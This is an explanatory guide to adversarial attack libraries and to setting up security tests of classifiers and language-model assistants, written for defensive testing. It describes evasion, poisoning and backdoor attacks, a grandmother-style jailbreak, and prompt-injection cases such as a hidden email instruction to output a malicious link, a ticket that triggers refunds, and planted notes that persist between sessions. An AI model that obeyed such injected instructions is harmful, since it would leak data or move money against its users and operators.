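# Adversarial attack libraries for machine learning: finding weaknesses before attackers do

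## What an adversarial attack library is

An adversarial attack library is a reusable collection of attacks on machine-learning systems, with code to run them and score the results. Security teams use them to look for weaknesses in their own models before someone else exploits them. The target is the model or application being tested. Most of the well-known libraries are free and open-source. The older ones attack predictive models, which sort or score things, such as payments that may be fraudulent or emails that may be spam, while the newer ones attack language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI assistants.

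### How a model fails without a bug

Unlike ordinary software, whose rules programmers write explicitly, a machine-learning model gets its rule from data. A training procedure adjusts the model's numerical parameters until its outputs fit a large set of past examples. Nobody decides what the finished model will do with inputs unlike those examples, and an attacker can search for such inputs.

An imaginary payment company runs a fraud classifier behind a scoring interface. Merchants send in the details of a purchase and get back a score, and the company blocks anything above 3. Training has produced a simple formula: 0.004 times the amount in dollars, plus 1.5 if the account is under a month old, plus 0.8 if the delivery and billing addresses differ. A thief with a stolen card and a new account orders $400 of gift cards for delivery to a different address. The order scores 1.6 + 1.5 + 0.8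 = 3.9, and the company blocks it. The thief then places three orders of about $133 each. The classifier calculates every score correctly, but each order scores only about 2.8, so the thief gets the same $400 of gift cards.

Real classifiers have far more parameters than this, and the changes that fool them can be much harder to see. In *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016) describe adversarial examples as legitimate inputs with slight alterations that mislead a model, sometimes so slight that a person sees no difference. Corona, Biggio and Maiorca (2016) demonstrate this in *AdversariaLib* with a simple classifier trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. They altered the image of a 3 a little at a time, always in the direction that lowered the classifier's score for "3" fastest. After a few changes, the classifier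 labeled the image a 7, although it looked nothing like a 7 to a human.

A scanner for known software flaws does not find this sort of weakness, because it compares the versions of a system's components with published flaws or searches source code for patterns known to be dangerous. Such a scanner is the right tool for some of the problems in an AI product. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's AI red team found a video-processing application running an outdated copy of FFmpeg, a common video component. An attacker could upload a crafted video file and reach resources inside the company's network. The remedy was to run a newer version of FFmpeg in an isolated environment.

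The fraud classifier has no outdated version to replace. Its weakness lies in the learned numbers, and a tester can find it only by sending inputs and checking the outputs. Ian Webster encountered a similar problem while leading language-model engineering at the chat company Discord. The vulnerability scanners of the time could not handle malicious instructions in a model's input, according to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that testers can usually reproduce and explain a conventional flaw, whereas a prompt that draws a harmful reply from a language model once may not do so again, and nobody may know why it worked. They advise testing for both kinds of weakness.

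### What the attacker can see

An attacker with white-box access can see the model's parameters and gradients. A gradient shows how much a small change in each input feature would change the output, so the attacker can use it to decide how to alter the input. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) also describes grey-box cases, in which the attacker lacks the parameters but, for example, knows the model's architecture or has some of its training data.

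The thief in the example has black-box access. The payment company's security team can have white-box access if the model's builders cooperate. The team should usually want it, because an outsider may find the same weaknesses without gradients, though more slowly.

Restricting attackers to black-box access protects a model less than one might expect. Corona and colleagues describe the standard way around this restriction. The attacker gathers data resembling the target's training data, sends it to the target, and records the labels it returns. The attacker then trains a surrogate model on the labeled data and attacks the surrogate with full white-box access. Inputs that fool the surrogate often fool the target too. In earlier experiments by the same group, attacks using a surrogate trained on relatively few examples evaded the target with high probability.

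### Four families of attack on predictive models

IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* sorts attacks by what the attacker does to the model: evasion, poisoning, extraction and inference.

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input at the time of use so that the model gives a wrong answer. Examples are the thief who splits one order into three and a spammer who writes "v1agra". Nicolae and colleagues define this formally. Let C(x) be the class that the model assigns to input x. In an untargeted attack, the attacker looks for a change δ such that C(x + δ) ≠ C(x), while in a targeted attack the attacker looks for one such that C(x + δ) = y, for some class y of the attacker's choice. In both cases the attacker keeps δ small, as measured by the number of features that change, the largest change to any one feature, or the overall distance between the original and changed inputs.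 These measures suit images, but for the fraud classifier a more useful limit is what a thief can alter, which includes the amount of an order but not the age of the account.

In a poisoning attack, which comes earlier, the attacker changes the training data, or the model itself before use, to alter its later behaviour. Spammers who open accounts with a mail provider and mark their own messages as "not spam" are poisoning the filter if the provider retrains it on those reports. Nicolae and colleagues note that companies often train on data they do not control, such as data from social media or crowdsourcing. They add that an attacker may want to ruin the model's accuracy in general, cause one particular error, or plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that produces the attacker's chosen output. A tester needs a copy of the training process to test poisoning, but only the scoring interface to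 try evasion.

Extraction means copying a model's behaviour or parameters by querying it. A property website's rival could submit thousands of descriptions of imaginary houses, record each valuation, and train its own model on the results. The rival avoids the cost of the original research and can also use the copy as the surrogate for an evasion attack.

Inference attacks try to reveal information about a model's training data. Suppose a hospital trains a model on the records of patients at an HIV clinic. Someone who already has a neighbour's medical details submits them to the model and sees that its prediction is unusually confident. Without seeing the hospital's database, the attacker concludes that the neighbour was a patient at the clinic.

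*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the official US taxonomy of the field, published by the standards agency NIST, groups attacks slightly differently. It treats extraction and inference together as privacy attacks, and adds a misuse category for generative systems, which produce text or images.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

When a company builds an application on a language model, the company's instructions, the user's message and any documents the application fetches all reach the model as text. Models often fail to distinguish instructions from material they should only read. Most attacks on language models exploit this weakness or the limits of the model's safety training.

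A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. One old trick is to ask the chatbot to play the user's late grandmother, who used to recite forbidden recipes as bedtime stories. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* includes a test of this type.

Prompt injection places instructions in a model's input that override those of the operator, who runs the application. It is direct when the user types the instructions. For example, a customer might tell a shop's chatbot to ignore its rules and reveal the staff discount code. If this works, the customer has overridden the shop's instruction to keep the code secret, rather than a restriction the developer trained into the model.

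Indirect prompt injection arrives in a document, web page or tool result, so the attacker doesn't have to interact with the application. Bullwinkel and colleagues use the example of an assistant that summarises email. A scammer targets the user by sending a message with hidden text that tells the assistant to drop its previous instructions and output a malicious link. The user asks for a summary, gets the link, and may well click on it.

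The damage depends on what the application can do. For example, a company assistant might read support tickets and call tools, which are functions that look up customers, issue refunds or send messages. Anyone can give the model text by filing a ticket, and if the model follows an instruction in a ticket, it may move money. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend assuming that a language model that receives untrusted input can produce any output, and that it will reveal any private information in that input.

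### The working parts

Libraries differ widely in size and vocabulary, but they have much the same components. The attack defines the attacker's goal and what they may change. Against the fraud classifier, the goal is a score of 3 or less on an order that still gets the goods delivered. The attacker may change the order's amount and timing, but not the fact that the account is new. In tools for language models, the unit is usually a probe, a packaged test made up of attack inputs with a stated aim.

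The target connection sends inputs to the target and returns its outputs. Its design depends on what access the attack needs. In the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, as Nicolae and colleagues describe it, a black-box attack needs little more than predictions, so any Python function that returns them can stand in for the model. White-box attacks also need gradients, and the toolbox has a separate interface for models that supply them.

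The search procedure picks the next input to try. It may work through a fixed list of prompts or use each answer to choose a better attempt. It stops when the attack succeeds or it has used up the query budget, the number of model calls that the tester allows.

The detector, which some tools call a scorer or a judge, decides whether an attempt succeeded. For the fraud classifier, it compares two numbers and checks that the altered order is still worth stealing. For a language model, it has to interpret the reply, which is much less reliable. According to Rubinlake's *Garak*, a consultancy's assessment of the tool, most of garak's detectors look for keywords or use a classifier, so a person needs to review the hits.

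Finally, the report lists the attempts and gives an attack success rate, the share of attempts that the detector counts as successful. Language models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so garak requests ten replies per prompt by default. A result of 840/840 means that its detector found nothing wrong with any of 840 replies, ten to each of 84 prompts, but this result doesn't cover other prompts an attacker might send.

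### Libraries, benchmarks and red teams

A benchmark gives every model the same fixed set of tests so that their scores can be compared. An attack library is meant for use on one's own system, and its contents change as people invent new attacks.

The two can overlap. Papernot and colleagues built the CleverHans library partly so that researchers could benchmark defences with the same attack code. Without shared code, they argued, a good score might mean that the model was robust or only that the attack was weakly implemented. They therefore treated any bug fix that changed a benchmark result as a breaking change, which required a new major version number. They also claimed that high accuracy against CleverHans attacks would assure researchers that a model was robust. That claim is too strong, because a correctly implemented attack can still be the wrong one for the model.

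A human red team is a group of people who attack a system as an adversary would, without a fixed list of attacks. NVIDIA describes the work as exploration in which novelty matters more than repeatability. In one operation that Bullwinkel and colleagues report, the team used prompts in a less common language to find out which internal functions an application had. It then planted an indirect injection that made the application write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to take private user data. The team wrote the injections by hand, and the attack depended on understanding how the whole application fitted together.

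Red teams do use libraries. Bullwinkel and colleagues credit PyRIT, Microsoft's own library, with helping them move from fully manual probing to a mixture of manual and automated work, and with finding serious weaknesses faster. They still rely on people to set priorities, design attacks on whole systems and recognise new types of harm. When Microsoft released PyRIT, it said in a statement quoted by SecurityWeek that the tool "is not a replacement for manual red teaming".

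### From AdversariaLib to Promptfoo

In a 2016 report, Corona and colleagues at the University of Cagliari described AdversariaLib, which they believed to be the first open-source library for this purpose. It could train a classifier, attack it and store the results, but its only attack was the gradient-based evasion from the example of the 3 and the 7. The researchers hoped others would add more.

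CleverHans, which also has a report from 2016, grew faster. Its contributors came from Pennsylvania State University, Google Brain and many other institutions, and by version 2.1.0 in 2018 it had eleven attack methods, all of them evasion attacks. Its intended users were researchers and model developers.

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, or ART, followed in 2018. IBM started it and later donated it to the Linux Foundation for AI, though IBM Research says its team still leads development. Besides neural networks, ART supports the decision trees and similar models that companies use on tables of data, for example to detect fraud. It also grew to cover all four attack families. The project's current documentation, Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, lists more than fifty entries for evasion alone, though several are the same attack written for different machine-learning frameworks. In 2021 Microsoft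 released Counterfit, a command-line tool that let security staff run attacks from existing libraries.

Language models then required different tools. One is garak, a scanner that by default runs every probe it has. Leon Derczynski's copyright notice on it dates from 2023, and the project has since moved to NVIDIA, which maintains it with outside contributors. Rubinlake counts three releases between May and September 2026. *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026), from the comparison site Agent Security Index, lists v0.17.1 of 16 October 2026 as the latest release, using dates from the projects' code repositories.

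PyRIT began in 2022 as a set of scripts for Microsoft's own red team, and Microsoft (2024) released it to the public in February 2024. Munoz and Minnich (2024) wrote that it was needed because older red-teaming methods did not suit the unpredictable output and varied designs of generative systems. Microsoft still owns PyRIT. According to Rubinlake's *PyRIT*, version 1.0.0 did not come out until 24 July 2026, and version 1.1.0 followed on 4 September.

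Promptfoo has changed owners most recently. Webster and Michael D'Angelo founded the company in 2024 to help developers test AI applications. In March 2026 they agreed to sell it to OpenAI. They promised in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that the tool would remain open-source. OpenAI said it would build the technology into Frontier, its platform for running AI agents in companies. Agent Security Index now lists Promptfoo as part of OpenAI and gives its latest release as version 0.125.1, dated 25 October 2026.

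The three main libraries for language models belong to NVIDIA, Microsoft and OpenAI, which also sell AI products that people test with these libraries. This arrangement is awkward, but it is less worrying because the code is open. Outsiders can read the tests and add any they think are missing, though the owner still decides what goes into the official release.

### The claim behind a shared library

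The case for sharing this code rests on the claim that a shared library lets teams without machine-learning expertise find weaknesses before an attacker does. Corona and colleagues already wanted to anticipate attackers in 2016, but the point about expertise became prominent later. NVIDIA says on its *garak* site that the tool "aims to lift the LLM security poverty line", meaning that it aims to give basic testing to organisations that could not otherwise afford it.

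There is some evidence for this. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple techniques often work as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better, and that real attackers tend to prefer them. A team that can only run known, simple attacks is therefore at least testing against the type it is likely to face.

Rubinlake warns that PyRIT is a toolkit for red-team operators and that choosing objectives, targets and scorers still takes security knowledge. A library may save a team from writing an attack, but the team still has to work out which attacks matter and whether a reported success is real. Attackers can download the same code, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that PyRIT can jailbreak a target automatically with the help of uncensored versions of powerful models. The defending team has an advantage because it can test before release and with better access than an outsider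 has, but it loses that advantage if it does not fix what it finds.

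## Setting up a test of a machine-learning system

A library supplies the attacks, but the team must provide everything specific to its own system. The team first writes down the harm it is testing for, the attacker's access, and the query budget. It then chooses attack families that fit, connects the library to the target, isolates the test from live systems, and records the versions and settings.

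Two invented cases show what this involves. One is the payment company's fraud classifier, with its three-part formula and cut-off at 3. The other is the company assistant that reads support tickets and calls tools. The company rents the language model from a provider and lets the assistant issue refunds of up to $50 without staff approval. After each ticket, the assistant adds a note to the customer's record and reads that note the next time the customer writes.

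### Harm, access and query budget

If the harm is stated vaguely, a test can find no weakness in a system that is easy to rob. Suppose the payment company's team asks whether a thief with a new account can get a $400 order past the classifier. The answer is no, but a thief who splits the order into smaller ones still gets the gift cards. A better question is whether a thief can get $400 of goods in a day, in any number of orders.

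For the ticket assistant, the harm could be that someone files a ticket and receives a refund they are not owed or another customer's personal details. The team can check for both in the refund log and outgoing messages, which is easier than judging whether a reply looks suspicious.

The attacker's access needs to be described just as carefully. A merchant who uses the scoring interface sees the score, while a shopper learns only whether the order went through. Both have black-box access, but the merchant learns much more from each query. A dishonest merchant who guesses that the score is a weighted sum can work out the whole formula from four well-chosen orders.

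The thief has to search for the limit by trial and error. Knowing that the company blocks a $400 order, the thief tries $200, then $100, then $150, halving the remaining range each time. The true limit is $175, and after eight orders the thief knows it to within $2. A classifier with hundreds of inputs would take far more queries.

The team might therefore set a budget of 20 orders for the thief, whose stolen card will soon stop working, and one of 10,000 calls for its own search on a private copy. Weaknesses that appear only under the larger budget are less urgent but still matter, because an attacker who has trained a surrogate model can search it without sending the company any queries.

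The team should plan to test each malicious ticket repeatedly, because the assistant may treat the same ticket differently each time. If a ticket works on one attempt in 20, ten independent attempts have only a 40% chance of revealing the problem, while 59 attempts have a 95% chance. A stranger could easily file 59 tickets, so the team should allow at least 59 attempts for each ticket it tests.

### Choosing attack families

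With the harm and the access written down, the team can rule out many attacks before opening a library.

| | Fraud classifier | Ticket assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's access | Black-box. A thief sees whether an order goes through, and a dishonest merchant sees the score. | Black-box. Anyone can file a ticket and read the reply. |
| Team's access | White-box, including the training data. | The instructions, tools and logs, but not the rented model's parameters. |
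| Plausible attacks | Evasion, by changing the size and timing of orders. Extraction, by a merchant who copies the formula and uses it to plan an evasion. | Indirect prompt injection in a ticket, including instructions that end up in the customer's notes and take effect later. |
| Attacks ruled out | Poisoning: the company labels an order as fraud when the cardholder disputes it, and the thief doesn't control that. Inference: learning whose orders were in the training data doesn't get the thief any goods. Jailbreaks and prompt injection: no language model reads the order. | Poisoning: a customer has no access to the provider's training process. Extraction and inference: neither a copy of the model nor facts about its training data would produce a refund. Jailbreaks aimed at forbidden text: the attacker wants money or customer details. |

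Recording why an attack does or doesn't apply is as important as recording the decision, because the reasons can stop being true. If the payment company starts letting merchants mark blocked orders as genuine and retrains the classifier on those reports, a dishonest merchant can poison it with false reports. A team that wrote down only "poisoning: not applicable" may not notice that it has to reconsider.

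### The model alone or the whole application

The table also leaves out attackers who come in by routes other than the scoring interface or the ticket form. In March 2023 Microsoft described an exercise in which its AI red team played such an attacker, with traditional hacking skills and no knowledge of how to attack AI. The team assessed the effects of poor encryption on the endpoints that serve models, badly configured machine-learning workspaces, and overly broad permissions on the storage that held models and training data.

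The team also found a way to hide malicious code in a model file. Keras, a popular framework for building models, has a feature called the Lambda layer that lets developers store a custom calculation inside a model. The team used it to store malware. The attack works without the victim loading any code beyond the model itself. Microsoft concluded that traditional software threats can be particularly damaging in AI systems. The exercise was a proof of concept, and the company gave no figures for how common these weaknesses are.

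If the payment company's storage has the same fault, two entries in the table are wrong. An intruder who can read the model file has white-box access. One who can change the file can set the weight on new accounts to zero, so the $400 order scores 2.4 and goes through. This poisoning attack needs no training data or knowledge of gradients. The team would miss the attack if they ran a library only against their own clean copy of the classifier.

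For the assistant, testing the model alone can overstate or understate the risk. The model may request a $500 refund, which looks serious, but the refund tool would block anything over $50. Or the model may handle every test ticket safely because the test left out the customer notes, where an earlier ticket had planted an instruction. Testing the whole application avoids both mistakes, but it is slower and the results are harder to explain. If no refund appears, the model may have ignored the injected instruction, or a spam filter may have deleted the ticket before it reached the model.

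Both are therefore worth testing. Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) has testers first try individual prompts, then develop attack procedures, and finally attack the entire system.

### Connecting the library to the target

Microsoft's Counterfit, the command-line tool from 2021, illustrates the connection step. According to Microsoft's launch announcement, it began as a collection of scripts, each written to attack one model, and grew into a general tool for attacking many. In an earlier Microsoft survey, 25 of 28 organisations said they lacked the right tools to secure their AI systems.

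Counterfit wraps the existing libraries ART, TextAttack and AugLy. TextAttack rewords text to fool language-processing models, and AugLy alters images in everyday ways, such as blurring them or pasting emoji onto them. According to MITRE ATLAS's *ARSENAL*, Counterfit connects a model to these attacks through a Python class called CFTarget. The team writes its own version, which holds the model's address, sends inputs to the model and returns the predictions in a standard form. Any attack that suits the type of data and the available access can then use the same connection, so a team with three models and ten suitable attacks writes three connections instead of 30 scripts.

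Microsoft's *Counterfit* repository includes a practice target called CreditFraud. A few lines of Python load the target, set the attack and run it. The repository lists 13 attacks for tabular data like CreditFraud's, and the sample code uses HopSkipJump, an evasion attack that needs only black-box access.

The payment company's connection also has to turn each score into a decision, blocked or approved, because that is all the thief sees. It must enforce the limits on what the thief can change. Otherwise the attack may "succeed" by making the account five years old or ordering goods worth minus $50. The simplest solution is to let the attack vary only the amount of each order and have the connection fill in everything else.

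Newer tools require much the same information. *Traditional-ML Targets on Cloud*, a guide from the security vendor Dreadnode, gives an example connection to a fraud detector that specifies the detector's address, the request format, where to find the probabilities in the response, the number of classes, and the login details.

Counterfit is little use for testing the ticket assistant. Its 19 text attacks alter an input so that a model misreads it, and none plants an instruction for an assistant to follow. PyRIT and garak have suitable attacks, but a standard connection to the rented model would test only the model. To test the whole application, the team has to write a connection that files a ticket, waits for the assistant to finish, and collects the refund log and outgoing messages along with the reply.

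### Running an attack as part of a break-in

So far the tester has known where the model is, but a real intruder may have to find it first. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, worked with Microsoft on a tool that includes this stage. The tool, Arsenal, is a plug-in for CALDERA, MITRE's existing platform for imitating attacks on ordinary networks. In CALDERA, the tester installs small programs called agents on machines in the network. A central server then has the agents carry out a list of an attacker's actions, known as an adversary profile. Arsenal adds actions aimed at machine learning, drawn from ATLAS, MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

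One of Arsenal's profiles, ML Model Evader, ends with a Counterfit attack. MITRE ATLAS's *Autonomous Adversary Profiles* sets out the chain, which runs roughly as follows once an agent is on a machine inside the company:

1. CALDERA checks that Counterfit is available and installs it if necessary.
2. The agent collects the machine's network addresses and lists the ports on which it accepts connections.
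3. The agent finds out which other machines on the network are running and scans them for services.
4. Arsenal searches for TorchServe, a program that makes models available over a network. TorchServe has a management interface, which gives information about the models it hosts, and an inference interface, which accepts inputs and returns predictions. CALDERA stores what it finds for use in later steps.
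5. Arsenal matches each model to the address that returns its predictions.
6. Arsenal builds a Counterfit target from each address. The tester can choose a model and some images, and Counterfit attacks the model with HopSkipJump, the boundary attack or CopycatCNN.

HopSkipJump and the boundary attack alter an image so that the model mislabels it, while CopycatCNN trains a copy of the model. All three need only the model's predictions, so an attacker can run them without the model file.

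At the payment company, the chain could show that an office computer can reach the scoring server, which a test of the classifier alone would not reveal. But it would find the classifier only if the company served it with TorchServe, and the team would have to rewrite the last step for payment data because its automatic attacks work on images. Another profile, ML Model Thief, might be more useful without changes. It searches for files with common model extensions and copies them to the tester's server. If it finds the classifier's file, an intruder could have had white-box access.

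### From the 2023 launch to the 2026 playbooks

MITRE (2023) described the Arsenal plug-in as an "automated adversarial attack library" that would let security staff emulate attacks accurately without a deep background in machine learning. Microsoft said the plug-in would help security teams find and fix weaknesses in their models before an attacker could exploit them. Charles Clancy, a senior vice president at MITRE, argued that other automated tools were better suited to research into specific flaws than to the threats a system would face inside a company's network.

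The chain partly supports this claim, because a tester doesn't have to write an attack or find the model by hand, but someone still has to interpret the result. In its announcement, MITRE reported no trial with staff who lacked the background. It acknowledged that the tool had only "a limited number of adversary profiles", drawn from public information, and said that it and Microsoft planned to keep adding profiles.

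Arsenal and Counterfit, the tool it depends on, appear to have had little maintenance since 2023. MITRE ATLAS lists three profiles on Arsenal's repository page, all under the date June 2023. Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source projects, recorded in November 2024 that Arsenal's code had last changed on 7 August 2023, five months after the tool's launch. Its March 2025 record for Counterfit gives 4 October 2023 as the last change and counts 24 open issues. Neither project's owner had formally archived it by then, but Counterfit's installation instructions use Python 3.8, which Python's developers stopped supporting in 2024. A team can learn from both tools but should expect to make its own repairs if it relies on them.

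CALDERA itself is in better health, although its developers do not maintain Arsenal, according to the project description reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *caldera*. MITRE's *Ready for the Next 250 Years* (2026) says the organisation is contributing CALDERA to the Apache Software Foundation, which oversees many open-source projects, and will stay involved. Minutes in the foundation's *Caldera* (2026) show that in April a project mentor suggested it might be time to retire CALDERA from the foundation's incubator, because the team would not use the mailing lists. By June the team had moved the code to Apache but had not yet made a release there.

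MITRE has since turned to language models, which Arsenal's profiles did not cover. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes new emulation playbooks from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense. The initial scenarios include prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot, which is much closer to the ticket assistant than anything in Arsenal. The code uses Ansible, a tool for automating tasks across computers, and lets testers choose which model to attack. In May 2026 the public release and the new CALDERA plug-ins were still only planned, so a team should check what is available before building a test around them.

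### Isolating the test

If the ticket assistant follows an injected instruction during a test on a live system, it may refund real money or email a customer's address to a stranger. The team should therefore test it with a copy of the refund tool that only writes to a log, a mail server that delivers nothing outside the test, and a database of invented customers. An invented name in an outgoing message is also clear proof of a leak.

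Testing the fraud classifier can also do harm, even though it only returns numbers, because the payment company may save the orders it scores and use them for retraining. Thousands of artificial orders from the testers could then poison the training data and distort the next version of the model. The team should test a separate copy of the classifier and keep the test orders out of the training data.

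The tools and model files need isolation too. Microsoft recommends running models inside containers or virtual machines, with firewalls and network monitoring. Its Keras experiment shows why this matters for a model from a public repository. MITRE advises running the CALDERA server on a secure network, away from the internet, because its web interface has only basic security features. An outsider who took over that server would control the agents the company had installed on its own machines.

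### Recording versions and settings

A small change in settings can look like a change in the model. Suppose the payment company lowers its cut-off from 3 to 2.8 between two tests. The company now blocks all three of the thief's orders, which score just over 2.83 each. The classifier hasn't changed, and four orders of $100 would still get through at 2.7 each. A team that didn't record the cut-off might conclude that the model had become harder to evade.

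The list is longer for the assistant. Microsoft's *pyrit.prompt_target.HuggingFaceEndpointTarget*, the reference page for one of PyRIT's connections, lists settings a tester can choose for the model, including its name and address, two controls on how much its wording varies (temperature and top-p), and the maximum length of a reply. The default maximum is 400 tokens, or roughly 300 English words. If a reply is cut off before the part that matters, the detector may count a successful attack as a failure.

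The team should also save the operator's instructions, the tool definitions, the customer notes, the text of every ticket, and the versions of the library and detector. It should record the date, because a provider may update a rented model without changing its name. For attacks that involve random choices, it should keep the random seed, the number that lets the software repeat those choices. Counterfit logs the attacks it runs. Microsoft suggests repeating scans to establish a baseline and measure progress, but the comparison is only useful if the team knows what else changed between scans.

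### The eight phases of OWASP's manual

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) divides red teaming into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used guidance on software security, released the manual on 20 October 2026. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to it, described the phases in more detail when the draft opened for comment in July.

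Planning covers the objectives, the mix of skills on the team and the rules of engagement, so the statement of harm and the query budget belong there. In reconnaissance, testers gather information about the target, such as which family of models it uses, which they may infer from how it refuses unsafe requests. A team testing its own assistant can look this up but may still want to know how much an outsider could discover.

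In attack surface mapping, testers chart every point where someone can reach or influence the system, then apply a catalogue of known threats to that map. This corresponds to choosing attack families, but is more thorough than working from the harm and access alone. Connecting, isolating and recording prepare for the exploitation phase, when the testers run the attacks, and for the reproducible findings that OWASP wants. They don't have phases of their own.

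In the persistence phase, the team tests whether a compromise can outlast a single session, for instance by corrupting an agent's memory. The fraud classifier has no memory between orders, so the team can skip most of this phase for it. The assistant keeps customer notes, so the team should test whether an instruction in one ticket can affect the next. Impact assessment, reporting and remediation come after the attacks.

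OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* gives a shorter sequence, which also has testers study the system before identifying threats. The fraud classifier needs little study because it has only three inputs. OWASP's order is safer for the assistant, because a team that thought only about the ticket form could easily overlook the notes and choose its attacks without considering them.

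## Attacks on classifiers and other predictive models

After the payment company connects its fraud classifier to a library, its team has to choose attacks and understand what they do. Teams usually look for attacks in four libraries.

| Library | Attacks it holds | What the tester supplies | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART | Evasion, poisoning, extraction and inference | A model in ART's wrapper, some data, and settings for the attack | Altered inputs, poisoned training data, a copied model, or guesses about the training data |
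| Foolbox | Evasion, mainly against image classifiers | A neural network, inputs with their correct labels, and a limit on the size of the change | Altered inputs, and whether each one fooled the model |
| SecML | Evasion and poisoning, including against older types of model | A model, data, and a method for searching | Altered inputs or poisoned data, a record of the search, and a curve of accuracy against attack strength |
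| TextAttack | Evasion by changing words or characters | A text classifier and texts with their correct labels | Reworded texts, with the predictions before and after |

Catal and Günther (2024), in *AdvSecureNet*, counted 31 attacks in Foolbox and 39 in SecML, which takes some of its attacks from Foolbox and CleverHans. They judged that neither library was still actively maintained, although both had received contributions that year. They were presenting a competing library, so teams may want to check the projects' recent activity themselves.

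According to the *art.attacks* page of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), each attack has a list of requirements, and the library can check a model against them. This helps users avoid choosing an attack that cannot run on their model.

### Evasion as an optimisation problem

There are two common ways to state the search for an evasive change δ to an input x as an optimisation problem:

- Fixed budget: maximise L(x + δ, y) while keeping ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.
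- Minimum norm: minimise ‖δ‖ while making C(x + δ) ≠ y.

Here C is the classifier, y is the correct class, ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, and ε is the largest size allowed. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model gives the correct class a lower probability. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's parameters, while a fixed-budget attack raises it by adjusting the input. In both problems the altered input must stay within the valid range, such as 0 to 255 for a pixel.

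A classifier with three inputs is small enough to attack by hand. It has weights of 2, −1 and 0.5 and a bias of −0.5, and it flags an input if the score is above 0:

score = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 0.5

The input (0.6, 0.4, 0.2) scores 1.2 − 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the classifier correctly flags it. The attacker wants to lower the score to 0 or below.

### The one-step gradient-sign attack

The gradient of the loss, g, contains one number for each feature, which shows how fast the loss rises as that feature rises. For a small change,

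L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

If the attacker may move each feature by at most ε, each term gᵢδᵢ is largest when the feature moves by the full ε in the direction of its gradient. The best change is therefore

δ = ε · sign(g)

where the sign is +1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. This is the fast gradient sign method. It takes a single gradient calculation and needs white-box access. For a targeted attack, the attacker calculates the gradient of the loss for the class they want and moves in the opposite direction.

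In the example, the loss rises as the score falls, so the attacker lowers x₁ and x₃, which have positive weights, and raises x₂, which has a negative weight. With ε = 0.15, the input becomes (0.45, 0.55, 0.05). The score falls by 0.15 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.525, to −0.125, and the classifier no longer flags the input.

All three features contribute to the fall, and the total effect can grow with the number of features. If a linear model had 10,000 inputs with weights averaging 0.5 in size, changing each input by only 0.001 could move the score by 5. This helps explain why an attacker can change a model's output by altering an image too slightly for a person to notice.

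### Projected gradient descent

The approximation above is exact for a linear model, so one step finds the strongest attack within the budget. The loss of a neural network curves, and a slope measured at the original input may be wrong a short distance away. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes smaller steps of size α and measures the slope again after each one:

xₖ₊₁ = project(xₖ + α · sign(gₖ))

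The projection moves the input back to the nearest point within the budget. If the budget limits the change in each feature to ε, the attack cuts any larger change back to ε. If the budget limits the straight-line distance from the original, Nicolae and colleagues scale down the changes in all features by the same factor.

With steps of 0.05, the score in the example goes from 0.4 to 0.225, then 0.05, then −0.125. If the budget is only 0.10, the projection cancels the third step, the score stays at 0.05, and the attack fails. Against neural networks, testers often run PGD from several random starting points because a single search can get stuck.

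By default, AutoAttack in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) runs PGD, two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, a minimum-norm attack called DeepFool, and Square, which doesn't use gradients. ART's *art.attacks.evasion* page gives AutoAttack's default budget as 0.3 per feature. That is almost a third of the full range for pixels scaled from 0 to 1, but only 30 cents for an order amount in dollars, so testers have to set the budget to suit their data.

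### Fixed budgets and smallest changes

A fixed-budget attack gives a yes or no for each input. In the example, it fails at 0.10 and succeeds at 0.15. A minimum-norm attack finds the point in between where the answer changes. Each 0.01 of change per feature lowers the score by 0.035, so the smallest change that reaches the boundary is 0.4/3.5, or about 0.114. The answer depends on how the tester measures size:

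| Measure of size | Smallest change | Altered input |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change to any feature | 0.4/3.5 ≈ 0.114 | (0.486, 0.514, 0.086) |
| Straight-line distance | 0.4/√5.25 ≈ 0.175 | (0.448, 0.476, 0.162) |
| Sum of all changes | 0.4/2 = 0.2 | (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) |

The last row changes only x₁, because that feature has the largest weight. This measure suits an attacker who pays for every change.

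DeepFool treats the model as linear around the current input, moves the input to where the decision boundary would be under that approximation, and repeats until the class changes. On a linear model, one step is enough. The Carlini and Wagner attack minimises the size of the change to the input plus a penalty for failing to change the class, and adjusts the balance between them.

A team that has the smallest successful change for each input in a test set can calculate the attack success rate for every budget. For example, if 20 of 100 inputs need a change of 0.05 or less and 70 need 0.15 or less, the success rates at those budgets are 20% and 70%. Against a neural network, these figures may be too low, because the search finds only changes that work but may miss smaller ones.

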